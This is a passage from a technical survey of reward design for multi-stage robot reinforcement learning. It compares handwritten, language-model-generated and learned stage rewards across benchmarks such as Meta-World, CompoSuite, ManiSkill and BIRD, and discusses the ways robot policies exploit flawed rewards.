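The 2024 MOORE paper, for example, reported success rates on ten tasks of 88.7% for MOORE and 71.8% for Soft Modularization. But MOORE had been trained on the second set of rewards and Soft Modularization on the first. When McLean and colleagues used the second set for both, Soft Modularization was slightly ahead, with 84.9% to MOORE's 83.2%.

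The correction is less certain on 50 tasks. MOORE's published lead of 11.9 points disappears in the table above. But another table in *Meta-World+* lists MOORE's score with the second rewards as 72.0%, not 65.3%, which would leave it about six points ahead.

Some published results can no longer be checked. For PCGrad, a method that alters the updates for different tasks when they conflict, the published success rates were 90% on ten tasks and 70% on 50. McLean and colleagues got 70.5% and 45.8% with the first set of rewards, and suspect that the original work used a version of Meta-World that no longer exists. Their new release keeps both sets of rewards as named options, and they ask researchers to report which version they used and to run the comparison methods themselves. The same advice applies to anyone who improves a reward halfway through a project, because results from before and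 after the change are not comparable.

### Four rewards for 256 tasks

CompoSuite combines four robot arms, four objects, four obstacles and four objectives into 256 tasks, a count also given in *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (2025), which uses the benchmark. These tasks need only four reward formulas, because the formula depends only on the objective. Adding a fifth arm or a fifth objective would create 64 more tasks, but only the objective would require a new formula.

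The table shows the maximum reward per step for each stage. The robot receives the highest reward for which it currently qualifies, not the sum.

| Stage | Pick and place | Push | Trash can | Shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the object | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Grasp it | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Lift it | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Turn the gripper to face the shelf | – | – | – | 0.8 |
| Approach the goal | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
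| Lower or drop the object | 0.9 | – | 0.95 | – |
| Success | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every task has the same maximum reward, which the robot earns only by succeeding. The rewards in the trash-can column also work well at the moment of release. A robot holding the object above the can earns up to 0.7 per step, and the reward rises to 0.95 as soon as the robot lets go, while the object is still falling.

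### When a reward can be reused

The grasp term transfers well because it checks whether the robot has grasped the object, not how. Mendez and colleagues chose objects that need different grips: the box from above, the dumbbell by its bar, the plate by its edge and the hollow box by one of its sides. The robot receives 0.3 for any of these grips and has to find a suitable one itself. The cabinet-door reward instead compares the gripper's angle with angles that the designers calculated for each handle, which gives the robot more guidance but makes the reward harder to reuse. For the same reason, a reward can transfer between robots even when a policy can't. Mu and colleagues note that a policy for a two-finger gripper is almost useless for a three-finger one, though the same reward for approaching, grasping and moving an object could train policies for both.

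This approach is limited when there are obstacles. CompoSuite's reward for reaching depends on the straight-line distance from the gripper to the object, even when a wall stands between them. The straight-line potential in the lava grid has the same weakness.

Objectives can also interfere with each other. In a pushing task, the shared grasp term rewards the robot for holding the object, which could lead it to pick the object up and carry it instead. CompoSuite prevents this by ending the episode if the robot lifts the object. In a pick-and-place task, success requires the object to be in the bin and the gripper to be within about 8 cm of the object. Without the gripper condition, the robot could succeed by dropping the object in from above, as it does with the trash can.

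Meta-World has similar exceptions. Pushing and pulling a coffee mug use the same formula with different targets. Pressing a button from above also uses one formula, with or without a wall, but pressing a button horizontally uses a different formula when there is a wall. For picking an object out of a hole, the designers added a funnel-shaped boundary to keep the gripper from hitting the sides. A designer can't easily predict which combinations will need such changes, and so has to train a policy on at least some of them.

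CompoSuite's results show that shared rewards can be usable but not good. At least one trained agent had some success on every task but one. But agents trained on one task at a time succeeded only about 40% of the time after 10 million steps. Mendez and colleagues also had to modify PPO because early versions settled on poor behaviour too soon. They did not test how much the reward contributed to these problems.

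Tasks may not help each other even when their rewards are on the same scale. After training on 224 tasks, a single large network succeeded 41% of the time on combinations it had not practised. A network built from separate modules for each arm, object, obstacle and objective, trained with the same rewards, succeeded 88% of the time. With the same rewards but only 56 training tasks, the single network succeeded 18% of the time and the modular one 8%.

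### What automation has to improve

An automatic method should reduce the human work needed for each additional category. For the cabinet door, Mu and colleagues replaced the handwritten reward with two yes-or-no tests, whether the robot has grasped the handle and whether the door is open far enough, and learned the rest of the reward from data. The tests required seven lines of code and one setting, which the researchers left at its default. If each new category takes an afternoon instead of a month, 50 categories will take a few months.

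Checking the rewards also takes time. Testing whether PPO can learn each of Meta-World's 50 tasks in 20 million steps takes a billion simulated steps, and the designer must repeat part of this after every revision. Training one policy on all 50 tasks took McLean and colleagues about 25 hours per run, compared with 6 hours for ten tasks. They used ten runs for each condition, and comparing two reward sets that way takes about 500 hours of computing.

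The method also has to keep rewards on comparable scales. A program or language model that writes each reward separately may not use the same range every time, so the designer should set one, for instance by requiring every reward to be 10 per step after success and less before it. Returns can still differ because some tasks take longer than others. In a 500-step episode, a robot that presses a button after 50 steps receives 4,500 for success before discounting, while one that needs 400 steps to assemble something receives 1,000. The designer should therefore compare the returns of trained policies as well as the reward formulas, and rescale the reward for any task whose returns are much higher or lower than the rest.

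## Having a language model write and revise the reward

Designers usually improve a reward by trial and error. They write a version, train a policy with it, watch what the robot does and change the code. Since 2023, researchers have used language models for most of these steps. The reward is still an ordinary program that computes a number from the simulator's state, so it runs quickly and a person can read it.

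### One round of the loop

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* breaks this process into steps that most published methods share. In the button-pressing run mentioned earlier, one round went like this:

1. A language model read a description of the task and the environment, and wrote eight candidate rewards.
2. A program checked that the code ran and returned usable numbers.
3. A standard algorithm trained a separate policy with each candidate.
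4. The program tested the policies, whose success rates ranged from 0% to 89%.
5. It kept the reward that had produced the best policy.
6. The language model received that reward's code, along with a record of how its terms for reaching, pressing and centring had changed during training. It then wrote a revised version for the next round.

Training takes the most compute, so some methods screen the candidates more strictly before it. In one set of experiments from the same paper, a program checked whether each candidate gave more reward to a scripted expert than to a policy acting at random, and it rejected none of about 600 candidates. The test was probably too easy, since even a reward for hovering near the button could pass it.

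Methods also differ in how they judge the trained policies. Supervised methods use the benchmark score, such as the success rate. Unsupervised methods have no access to that score and instead use a vision-language model to judge videos of the robot.

### The first versions

Two methods from 2023 established this approach. Both used GPT-4, so their results are now mainly of historical interest, but later methods still follow their designs.

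Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave GPT-4 the simulator's source code with the reward removed. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate rewards in each of five rounds, and the researchers repeated the whole search five times, for up to 400 training runs per task. They tested the method on 29 simulated tasks and report that its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of them. That figure seems to include ties, because 83% is 24 of the 29 tasks, and their detailed results show Eureka matching or beating the human rewards on 24.

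Eureka's feedback includes the value of each reward term at several points during training. If the term for reaching rises but the term for grasping stays at zero, the model can identify which part to change, which it could not do from a success rate of 0% alone. When Ma and colleagues removed this information and gave the model only the task score, the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

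*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) relied less on search and more on human help. An expert summarised the environment as a set of Python classes, and in some runs GPT-4 also saw an expert's reward for a similar task. On 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks, the resulting policies did about as well as or better than policies trained with expert rewards. After training, a person could watch a video of the robot and suggest changes in plain language. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% if GPT-4 had started from an expert's example, but helped less if it had not. The researchers wrote these comments themselves, using only the videos and learning curves.

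The example also led GPT-4 to separate the stages with conditions, instead of adding up the terms for approaching, grasping and lifting, as it tended to do without an example. Using conditions worked better for lifting a cube and for moving it to a target.

A language model can also make a compositional task easier by leaving part of it out. In one door-opening task, the generated reward beat the expert's partly because it omitted the last stage, in which the robot steadies the door. The policy still passed the benchmark's test, but a designer who cares about the last stage would have to notice that it was missing.

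### Measuring progress within each stage

*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds the stages of a task explicitly into the reward. Its method, PRM4RL, queries GPT-4o once and does no searching. GPT-4o lists the stages, such as "move to object" and "grasp object". It also writes a function that identifies the current stage from the state, and a measure of progress within each stage that should run from 0 to 1.

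Total progress is the number of finished stages plus the progress in the current one, so a robot halfway through the third stage is at 2.5. The method uses this total as the potential for potential-based shaping and adds a bonus for success. The policy also receives an encoded description of the current stage, much as a policy trained with a reward machine receives the machine's state.

PRM4RL succeeded almost every time on two of the harder tasks, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright. On the same tasks, Text2Reward, the benchmarks' own dense rewards and a reward for finished stages each succeeded less than 15% of the time. Zhang and colleagues did not compare PRM4RL with a method that searches, such as Eureka.

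In one test, the robot received its total progress as a reward at every step. The success rate rose at first and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The potential-based version did not have this problem. The cause may be the same as for the brick-stacking robot that would not let go.

The paper prints the code that GPT-4o wrote for picking up an object and placing it at a target, and it contains at least two mistakes. To measure progress towards the target, the code should divide the remaining distance by the original distance. Instead, it divides by the distance the object has already moved. If the robot has lifted the object 1 cm and the target is 30 cm away, progress in this stage is

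1 − 30/1 = −29,

and total progress falls from about 1 to −27. The second mistake comes at the end. When the object is close enough to count as delivered, total progress should rise to 4, but the code sets it to 1.

This function would mostly just give bad guidance if used as a potential, but if used as a reward at every step, it would reward the robot more for not finishing the task. A robot that has carried the object 22 cm and stops 8 cm short of the target would earn 2.64 per step, compared with 1 per step after delivery. It is unclear whether the researchers trained a policy with this version, but a check that only runs the code would probably miss both errors.

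To train one policy on many tasks with PRM4RL, the designer would also have to rescale the rewards to keep them comparable, because a task with two stages has a maximum progress of 2 and a task with six has a maximum of 6.

### Judging each stage from video

A success rate does not show how the robot succeeded. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes the Reward Design Agent (RDA), which searches in rounds as Eureka does, but GPT-5 first splits the instruction into stages and writes a reward term for each. After training, GPT-5 watches videos of each policy, scores every stage from 0 to 1 and explains each score. The reward with the highest average score goes forward, and GPT-5 revises both the code and the descriptions of the stages.

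In one task, a simulated humanoid robot had to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. An early policy moved the package to the target by leaning on it with the robot's torso, and the benchmark counted this as a success. GPT-5 gave the stage for placing both hands on the package a score of 0.5 and noted that the hands barely touched it.

The revised code multiplied the reward for moving the package by the smaller of the two hands' contact values. If the left hand's value is 0.8 and the right hand's is 0, the average is 0.4 but the smaller value is 0. The robot therefore earns nothing for moving the package until both hands touch it.

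The policy's alignment score, which rates how well its behaviour matched the instruction, had risen from 0.30 to 0.68 by the fifth round. Eureka's policy scored 0.28. The table gives the average alignment and success rate on two sets of tasks.

| Reward | 12 robot-arm tasks | 4 humanoid tasks |
|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.47 / slightly above 0.42 |
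| Benchmark's own dense reward | 0.68 / 0.74 | 0.25 / 0.08 |

The alignment scores come from GPT-4.1, not from people. RDA uses one OpenAI model to judge behaviour during its search, and another OpenAI model scores the result, which may favour RDA over Eureka. But some differences are obvious, such as Eureka's humanoid throwing the package to the target instead of pushing it.

Lee and colleagues also added RDA's parts to Eureka one at a time, testing on the package task and a task of plugging in a charger. Starting each round from the best policy of the previous one helped a little. Judging the videos then raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. Splitting the task into stages added only 0.02 to alignment but raised success to 1.0. The last gain is uncertain because each condition had only three runs, but judging the videos clearly mattered more for alignment than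 splitting the task.

Stage rewards written by a language model can conflict, just as handwritten ones do. In a basketball task, the rewards for catching the ball kept the humanoid from trying to throw it. The researchers suggest giving the policy the current stage as an input, which had helped Camacho and colleagues' block-stacking arm.

### Comparing the methods on equal terms

Papers on these methods use different language models, tasks and training algorithms, so their results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, by researchers at the University of Edinburgh, Anthropic and its fellows programme, addresses this with the Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design (BIRD). BIRD treats each method as a list of settings for the same loop. For instance, two methods that select rewards in the same way run the same selection code.

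The researchers implemented 14 published methods and compared six of them on 21 tasks:

- ten Meta-World tasks, such as opening a drawer and inserting a peg
- five tasks for simple simulated bodies in Gym MuJoCo, such as hopping and swimming
- four tasks from Assistax, in which a robot arm assists a person, for example by feeding them
- two HumanoidBench tasks, walking and crawling

Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, wrote all the rewards. Each search trained 40 policies, in five rounds of eight candidates, except for the method CARD, which trains one candidate per round and used about a tenth as much training.

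REvolve did best overall and fell behind only on HumanoidBench, where RDA did better. It keeps several groups of rewards and combines or alters members of each group, instead of refining only the best reward. No other method was consistently better than the rest. RDA, the only unsupervised method of the six, was less consistent on Assistax and HumanoidBench. The researchers suspect that success in these tasks is hard to judge from video.

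They also tested 30 individual design choices by switching each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD wherever it applied. These tests covered nine Meta-World and MuJoCo tasks, with five runs per condition. Only four choices clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each policy that earned the most from its own reward during training, instead of the final version
- summarising the feedback before giving it to the language model
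- ranking the candidates by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of the conversation

One of these could be a false positive. If "clearly" means that a 95% confidence interval lies above zero, about one in 30 useless choices would pass by chance.

Several of the choices without a clear benefit concern composition, such as putting a list of stages in the prompt, revising that list during the search and giving feedback on each reward term. The tasks were different from those used to test RDA, which may explain why these findings seem to conflict with RDA's own results. Reaching for a point or making a simulated body hop involves little that a model could divide into stages, and only a few of the nine tasks, such as inserting a peg, have a clear sequence. The results show that these choices do not help on every task, but they do not rule out a benefit on long tasks.

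### Two simple recipes

The researchers then tried to build a better method from simple parts. They started with RDA and tested 24 combinations of settings on four Meta-World tasks that the published methods had not fully solved. The last combination, which they call ERA-U, raised the average success rate on those tasks by 0.21 over RDA. It makes five additions:

- the language model describes the idea behind each reward before writing the code
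- the search uses each policy's best version according to its own reward
- the vision-language model scores each video twice on a continuous scale
- it sees numerical data about the robot's state as well as the video
- a new reward replaces the current one only if it scores higher

ERA-S is the same except that it ranks candidates by the benchmark's own reward or success test. Over all 21 tasks, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second. ERA-S was clearly better than REvolve, and ERA-U was clearly better than RDA, but the researchers claim no clear lead for ERA-U over REvolve. The top two kept their order when the researchers left out the tasks they had used for development, so the recipes were not just fitted to those tasks. The researchers present the recipes as evidence that simple choices and a small search can achieve a lot, and they expect further searching to produce better ones.

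### Why more rounds added little

Most of the improvement in BIRD came in the early rounds. The researchers think this is because most generated rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights instead of changing the structure.

As evidence, they measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's own reward, using a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. A distance of 0 means that two rewards have the same optimal policies. On the Meta-World tasks, random rewards had a distance of about 0.65. Rewards from three of the four methods they measured were already at about 0.2, and those from the fourth were at about 0.3. Over five rounds, no method's average changed by more than 0.06. Across 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose significantly in ten.

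This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because a reward can change a lot while staying the same distance from the benchmark's reward. That distance also had almost no correlation with how well the policies performed, so a search can find a better reward without getting closer to the benchmark's.

In a second experiment, the researchers used Eureka and divided a fixed number of candidates between rounds in different ways. With 16 candidates, the division made little difference on seven of the ten Meta-World tasks. On the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking and placing), writing all 16 in one round gave the worst results. These tasks have several stages, and the researchers note that feedback helps where a task is not already solved. With 80 candidates, a single round did about as well as ten rounds of eight.

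In 2023, Ma and colleagues found that two rounds of 16 candidates beat 32 candidates written at once. Newer models may write better rewards at the first attempt, leaving less for feedback to fix, but the tasks also differed. It makes sense for a designer to start with one large batch and add rounds only if none of the resulting policies succeeds reliably.

Adjusting a weight can still be the right fix when, as in brick stacking, the rewards for holding and finishing are badly balanced.

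### High scores for behaviour nobody wanted

A search finds rewards that raise whatever score it uses, even a flawed one. To check the scores in BIRD, two of the researchers rated whether the robot had completed the task in each of 257 video clips. For most clips, they also rated naturalness, meaning whether the robot had done the task in the way they expected. They did not know which method had produced each clip. The table gives the rank correlation between their completion ratings and the benchmark's score, where 1 means both put the clips in the same order.

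| Tasks | Clips | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 41 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.26 |

This is a small study, and the raters had helped design the benchmark. The Assistax figure is especially uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.76. On the 24 clips that both raters scored, their completion ratings had a correlation of 0.83, so they largely agreed on which robots had succeeded. They agreed less about naturalness, where the correlation was 0.54.

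The low correlations seem to have different causes on the two benchmarks. On Assistax, raters gave higher scores than the benchmark because the arm reached the person and held a plausible position, but the video often did not show whether the tool was touching the right spot. On HumanoidBench, raters gave much lower scores than the benchmark. Nine of the 67 clips earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers wrote two simple controllers, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned similar rewards. The benchmark's human-written reward is therefore at least partly at fault.

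The most worrying case was an Assistax policy for scratching a person's itch. It scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. Neither a person nor a vision-language model could have measured that force by watching the video.

Claude Opus 5 also had trouble distinguishing good policies from very good ones. On high-scoring clips, its completion ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. An unsupervised search relies on such ratings, so its feedback may become less reliable as the policies improve. Giving the model measurements such as speed and contact force would help where the video does not show them.

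### What the designer still has to supply

Having a language model write the reward can save a designer a lot of work. On average, one search in BIRD took about five hours on eight virtual processors for a Meta-World task, and about 24 hours on a high-end graphics processor for a humanoid task. ManiSkill's cabinet-door reward took its designers over a month. These tasks differ, but even several failed searches would take less of a designer's time than a month of designing by hand.

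The designer still has to describe the task, supply the environment and decide what counts as success. The description must include any requirements for how the robot does the task. RDA could correct the robot that leaned on the package only because the instruction was to stand behind the package, maintain contact and push. If the instruction had only been to get the package to the target, throwing it would have been acceptable.

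The environment must supply the quantities the reward code needs, such as object positions. As Mu and colleagues point out, Text2Reward assumes access to the task's source code and to instructions paired with working rewards. Those requirements are easy to meet in an established benchmark, but a designer with a new task may have to build the simulator first.

Deciding whether a task succeeded requires a test or a judge, and both need checking. While building BIRD, the researchers found inaccurate task descriptions and camera views that hid the result from the vision-language model. They found the camera problem by watching the clips themselves after the model had scored them.

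Human knowledge also improves the search. Ma and colleagues gave Eureka a human-written reward as its starting point on several tasks. On all of them, the resulting reward beat both the original and the one Eureka wrote unaided. They suggest that people are good at identifying which quantities matter but less good at combining them. In another experiment, a person gave Eureka written comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. The resulting humanoid ran a little slower than the one trained for the best score, but a large majority of 20 people preferred the way it ran.

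Most of these methods rely on a simulator, both to train dozens of policies and to give the reward code exact measurements. Xie and colleagues trained policies for picking up and stacking cubes in simulation, then moved them to a physical arm, which used a depth camera to estimate the cubes' positions. The arm no longer needed a reward, but if it had to keep learning in the real world, the reward would have to use only what the arm's sensors could measure.

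## Learning stage rewards from outcomes, demonstrations and comparisons

A reward program can only use quantities that someone has thought to measure and combine. Designers can instead train a network on examples of behaviour and use its output as the reward. The examples can be demonstrations, people's choices between two video clips, or past attempts sorted by a success test. Demonstrators need skill at the task. People comparing clips only need to judge which is better, but the method requires hundreds of their answers. A success test requires a few lines of code and a way to measure the result.

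### Learning from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would make the demonstrator's behaviour optimal, but many functions do. A reward of 0 everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, and a recording of someone grasping and placing a box fits both a reward for placing alone and a reward for both grasping and placing. *SARM* (2025), which presents a reward model for long robot tasks, says the approach scales poorly to such tasks partly because of this ambiguity and partly because it is sensitive to anything the robot cannot observe. Traditional versions also have to solve the reinforcement learning problem many times, as Mu and colleagues point out.

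Adversarial imitation trains two networks together instead. The discriminator learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and the policy earns more reward the more its behaviour resembles the demonstrations. Suppose a state makes up a share p_d of the demonstrated steps and p_a of the agent's steps. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of both, its best estimate that a step in that state came from a demonstration is

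p_d / (p_d + p_a).

Early in training, holding a door handle might make up 8% of the demonstrated steps and 2% of the agent's, so the discriminator outputs 0.8. Waving an empty gripper might make up 2% of the demonstrated steps and 8% of the agent's, so it outputs 0.2. The agent therefore earns more reward for holding the handle. Once the policy matches the demonstrations, the demonstrated and agent shares are equal in every state, and the discriminator outputs 0.5 for both actions.

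The policy still works, but the discriminator can't be used to train a new one. Mu and colleagues tested this by adding such a discriminator's output, with several weightings, to a reward for finished stages. Agents learned the original tasks, but when the researchers reused the final reward to train new agents on new objects, none of them learned.

### Learning from comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not demonstrate, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better. They trained a reward network so that the probability of choosing clip 1 would be

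e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards in the two clips. If the sums are 3 and 2, the predicted chance of choosing clip 1 is 73%. When people keep choosing the other clip, training moves the two sums towards each other and then past each other.

The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons per task did nearly as well as agents trained on the benchmark's own reward. Most of these tasks involved continuous movement, without a sequence of stages.

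When a task has several stages, many comparisons give the network little information. In *STAIR*, Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare clips of an expert policy opening a window, and found that people preferred clips from later in the task. Suppose a viewer values being in the pulling stage 10 points more than being in the reaching stage, and values doing either stage well at most 1 point. The viewer will then always prefer a clumsy pull to a perfect reach. That preference helps the network rank the stages, but gives it no information about how to reach or pull.

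Luan and colleagues studied comparisons within a stage using an artificial task with 100 stages and five possible actions in each. If the program picks two different stage-action combinations at random, there is only a 0.8% chance (4 in 499) that both come from the same stage. Choosing pairs within a stage made learning faster, especially when viewers strongly preferred some stages. The benefit should be smaller for a robot arm task with three equally long stages, because about a third of random pairs already come from the same stage.

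Their method does not need a list of stages. They train a network to estimate how hard it is to get from one state to another under the current policy, and mostly ask people to compare clips that are close by this measure. They report better results than earlier comparison methods on tasks with several stages, and competitive results on tasks with one stage.

A single choice between two clips also combines different qualities, since one clip may be faster and the other safer. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), people name the qualities themselves, such as speed or careful placement, and compare clips on each one. Across four real and two simulated long tasks, this method beat sparse rewards and ordinary comparisons by 38 percentage points. It also produced a dense measure of progress without anyone dividing the tasks into stages.

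### Sorting attempts by how far they got

Mu and colleagues' method, DrS, uses a discriminator, as adversarial imitation does, but trains it to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones instead of the agent from the demonstrator. A failed attempt remains a failure however good the policy becomes, and the program stores old attempts, so it always has failures to train on. If holding the handle makes up 8% of the steps in successful attempts and 2% in failed ones, the discriminator's output for those steps can stay near 0.8 instead of drifting to 0.5.

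For a task with several stages, DrS trains one discriminator per stage. It labels each attempt with the furthest stage it reached, even if the robot later fell back. The discriminator for stage k then learns to separate attempts that got beyond stage k from those that did not. For a cabinet door, with stage 0 for approaching, the sorting works like this:

| Attempt | Furthest stage | Discriminator 0 | Discriminator 1 | Discriminator 2 |
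|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never grasps the handle | 0 | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Grasps it but does not open the door far enough | 1 | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Opens the door but leaves it swinging | 2 | Success | Success | Failure |
| Opens the door and keeps it still | 3 | Success | Success | Success |

The robot can therefore learn how to approach the handle even from an attempt that never opens the door. Demonstrations are optional and count as attempts that reached the end.

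The reward for arriving in a state s′ that belongs to stage k is

R(s′) = k + α tanh(D_k(s′)).

D_k is the discriminator's score, which is positive when the state looks more like attempts that got further. The tanh function squeezes the score to between −1 and 1, and α, which Mu and colleagues set to 1/3, scales the result. In stage 1, a score of 1 gives a reward of 1.25 and a score of −1 gives 0.75.

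The choice of α keeps later stages better paid. With α = 1/3, the robot earns between 0.67 and 1.33 per step while holding the handle, and between 1.67 and 2.33 once the door is open. With α = 0.6, the ranges would be 0.4 to 1.6 and 1.4 to 2.6, so a robot could lose reward by opening the door. The highest reward in stage k stays below the lowest in stage k + 1 if

k + α < k + 1 − α, or α < 1/2.

This orders only the rewards for single steps. If success ended the episode, waiting could still earn more total reward than finishing, as in brick stacking. At the paper's discount factor of 0.8, a robot that waited in stage 2 forever could collect up to 2.33 / (1 − 0.8) ≈ 11.7, compared with a single reward of 3 for success.

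### Reusing the reward on new objects

Mu and colleagues learned rewards on one set of objects, froze them, and used them to train new agents on different objects in three ManiSkill task families. They learned the pick-and-place reward from 74 objects and reused it on about 1,600. For turning on a tap, they learned the reward from 10 taps and reused it on 50, and for cabinet doors, they learned it from four doors and reused it on six. Almost all of the 1,000-plus variants are therefore pick-and-place tasks, and the evidence on doors is thin because it covers so few of them.

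The learned reward beat the semi-sparse reward, which pays k per step in stage k, in all three task families. The learned reward did about as well as the handwritten rewards on pick-and-place and tap tasks, but Mu and colleagues do not claim this for doors. Two other learned rewards never led to a success. One was learned from demonstrations alone, and the other separated successful final states from all other states.

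The comparison with the semi-sparse reward may overstate the advantage of DrS. At a discount factor of 0.8, a reward 20 steps away counts for about 1% of its value, so an agent rewarded only for changing stage gets very little signal from a stage change that far ahead. A higher discount factor might have narrowed the gap. Only two side experiments, on crossing a grid and on running, tested a fully sparse reward, and agents did poorly with it in both.

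When Mu and colleagues merged the three stages of pick-and-place into two, agents trained on new objects still learned, but more slowly. With a single stage, which left only recorded success or failure to learn from, none of the new agents learned. The exact boundaries between stages mattered much less. Changing the distance at which an object counts as placed from 2.5 cm to 5 or 10 cm made little difference, because the final success test stayed the same.

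For the cabinet door, the benchmark's success test served as the last of the three stage tests, so people had to write only the two yes-or-no tests mentioned earlier. The code also counts an earlier stage as complete whenever a later one is, so a robot that lets go of the handle after opening the door does not fall back to stage 0. The brick-stacking robot's grasp reward lacked this protection.

### Learning the reward and the policy together

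DrS has to finish learning a reward before anyone can reuse it. *Multi-Stage Manipulation with Demonstration-Augmented Reward, Policy, and World Model Learning* (López Escoriza, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DEMO3, a faster method for learning a single task. DEMO3 learns the reward alongside the policy and a world model, a network that predicts the result of each action. The robot observes only camera images and its own joint positions, but it also receives a signal from the simulator indicating which stage it has reached.

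DEMO3 uses almost the same reward formula as DrS, with the discriminator's share limited to 1/3. Its labels are more precise because it labels each step by the furthest stage the robot reaches from then on. If a robot grasps a peg, drops it and never picks it up again, the steps before the grasp count as successes for the approach stage, and the steps after the drop count as failures. DrS would count the whole attempt as a success for that stage.

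The policy first learns to imitate the demonstrations. It then collects the first attempts, and planning with the world model gradually takes over. Half of the training examples initially come from the demonstrations. The table gives success rates in per cent. MoDem also uses demonstrations and a world model but learns no reward, and TD-MPC2 is the underlying algorithm without demonstrations.

| Tasks | Stages | Demonstrations per task | DEMO3 | MoDem | TD-MPC2 |
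|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ManiSkill arm tasks | 3 | 5 to 100 | 76.4 | 33.8 | 0.0 |
| 5 Meta-World tasks | 2 | 5 | 78.0 | 71.4 | 16.0 |
| 2 humanoid tasks | 3 | 5 | 92.0 | 41.7 | 16.7 |
| 4 Robosuite tasks | 1 | 5 to 20 | 87.5 | 25.3 | 0.0 |

A method that rewards the agent for exploring near the demonstrations did slightly better on Robosuite, at 90.5%, but stayed below 8% everywhere else.

The learned reward accounts for only part of DEMO3's lead. On the ManiSkill arm tasks, imitation and the repeated use of demonstrations improved results a lot without it. The learned reward helped most on longer tasks, such as inserting a peg, and when there were few demonstrations. It added little computing time, with 100,000 steps taking 5.2 hours instead of 4.8. On stacking a cube and inserting a peg, DEMO3 with two stages learned almost as fast as with a full dense reward.

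However, López Escoriza and colleagues got the demonstrations from agents they had trained with dense rewards and exact simulator measurements, so someone still had to write the kind of reward that the method is meant to make unnecessary. A person could demonstrate the tasks instead, but the researchers did not test this, and they ran all their experiments in simulation.

When everything is learned at once, the reward also keeps changing while the policy adapts to it. *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration and Stable Planning for Sparse-Reward Manipulation from Limited Demonstrations* argues that these changes make the world model's errors on unfamiliar states more harmful. Its method estimates the world model's uncertainty, explores when that uncertainty is high, and trains more often on rare examples of reaching a new stage. With 10 demonstrations, it beat earlier methods by an average of 17%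 on 16 simulated tasks, and its policies also worked on five real-world tasks without further training.

### How a policy exploits a learned reward

A reward network gives a number for every input, including states unlike anything in its training data, and some of those numbers will be too high. A policy trained to maximise the reward will tend to move towards the overrated states, even if they are rare, so a network that is accurate on recorded behaviour can still be a bad reward.

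Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Pong, a video game like table tennis. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward network learned only part of what mattered. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Collecting comparisons throughout training worked better because people could judge new behaviour as it appeared.

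DrS corrects its reward in a similar way during learning. If the policy finds a state with an undeserved high score, its attempts fail, the state becomes common among the failures, and the discriminator lowers its score. This correction stops once the designer freezes the reward for reuse. The stage tests still run, though, so a wrong score can change the reward by at most 1/3 in either direction and can't add the reward for a stage the robot has not reached. Neither limit holds if a network also determines which stage the robot is in.

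### Taking the stages from expert videos

Stage-Transition Dense Reward (STDR), a 2026 method by Yang and colleagues, uses a network to make that decision. It starts from 30 expert videos per task. A vision-language model divides each video into stages, and the method sets the number of stages, K, to the count found in most of the videos. One network then learns to recognise the stage from a short run of images, and another learns to estimate progress within it. The training target for progress is the share of the stage's time that has passed in the video.

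Before success, the reward is

k/K + p/K,

where k is the stage, counted from 0, and p is the progress within it, from 0 to 1. Halfway through the second of four stages, the robot earns 1/4 + 0.5/4 = 0.375 per step. Success earns 1. At the end of the last stage the formula also approaches 1, so a robot that waits just short of success can earn nearly as much per step as one that finishes.

The networks learn mostly from successful videos, so Yang and colleagues add several safeguards against unfamiliar states:

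- If the images look too unlike the training data, the stage goes back to 0.
- As the robot's situation becomes less familiar, the progress estimate relies more on the closest match in the expert videos, and beyond a limit it drops to 0.
- In tasks with a grasp, a separate network must confirm that the grip is stable before the stage can advance.

When the grasp check was removed, the reward moved on to the next stage before the robot had a secure grip, and the robot often went to the target with an empty gripper or dropped the object on the way. In a task with three stages, this mistake would raise the basic reward from 0.33 to 0.67 per step. The other safeguards have a drawback, because a better method that does not appear in the videos may also look unfamiliar and receive no reward.

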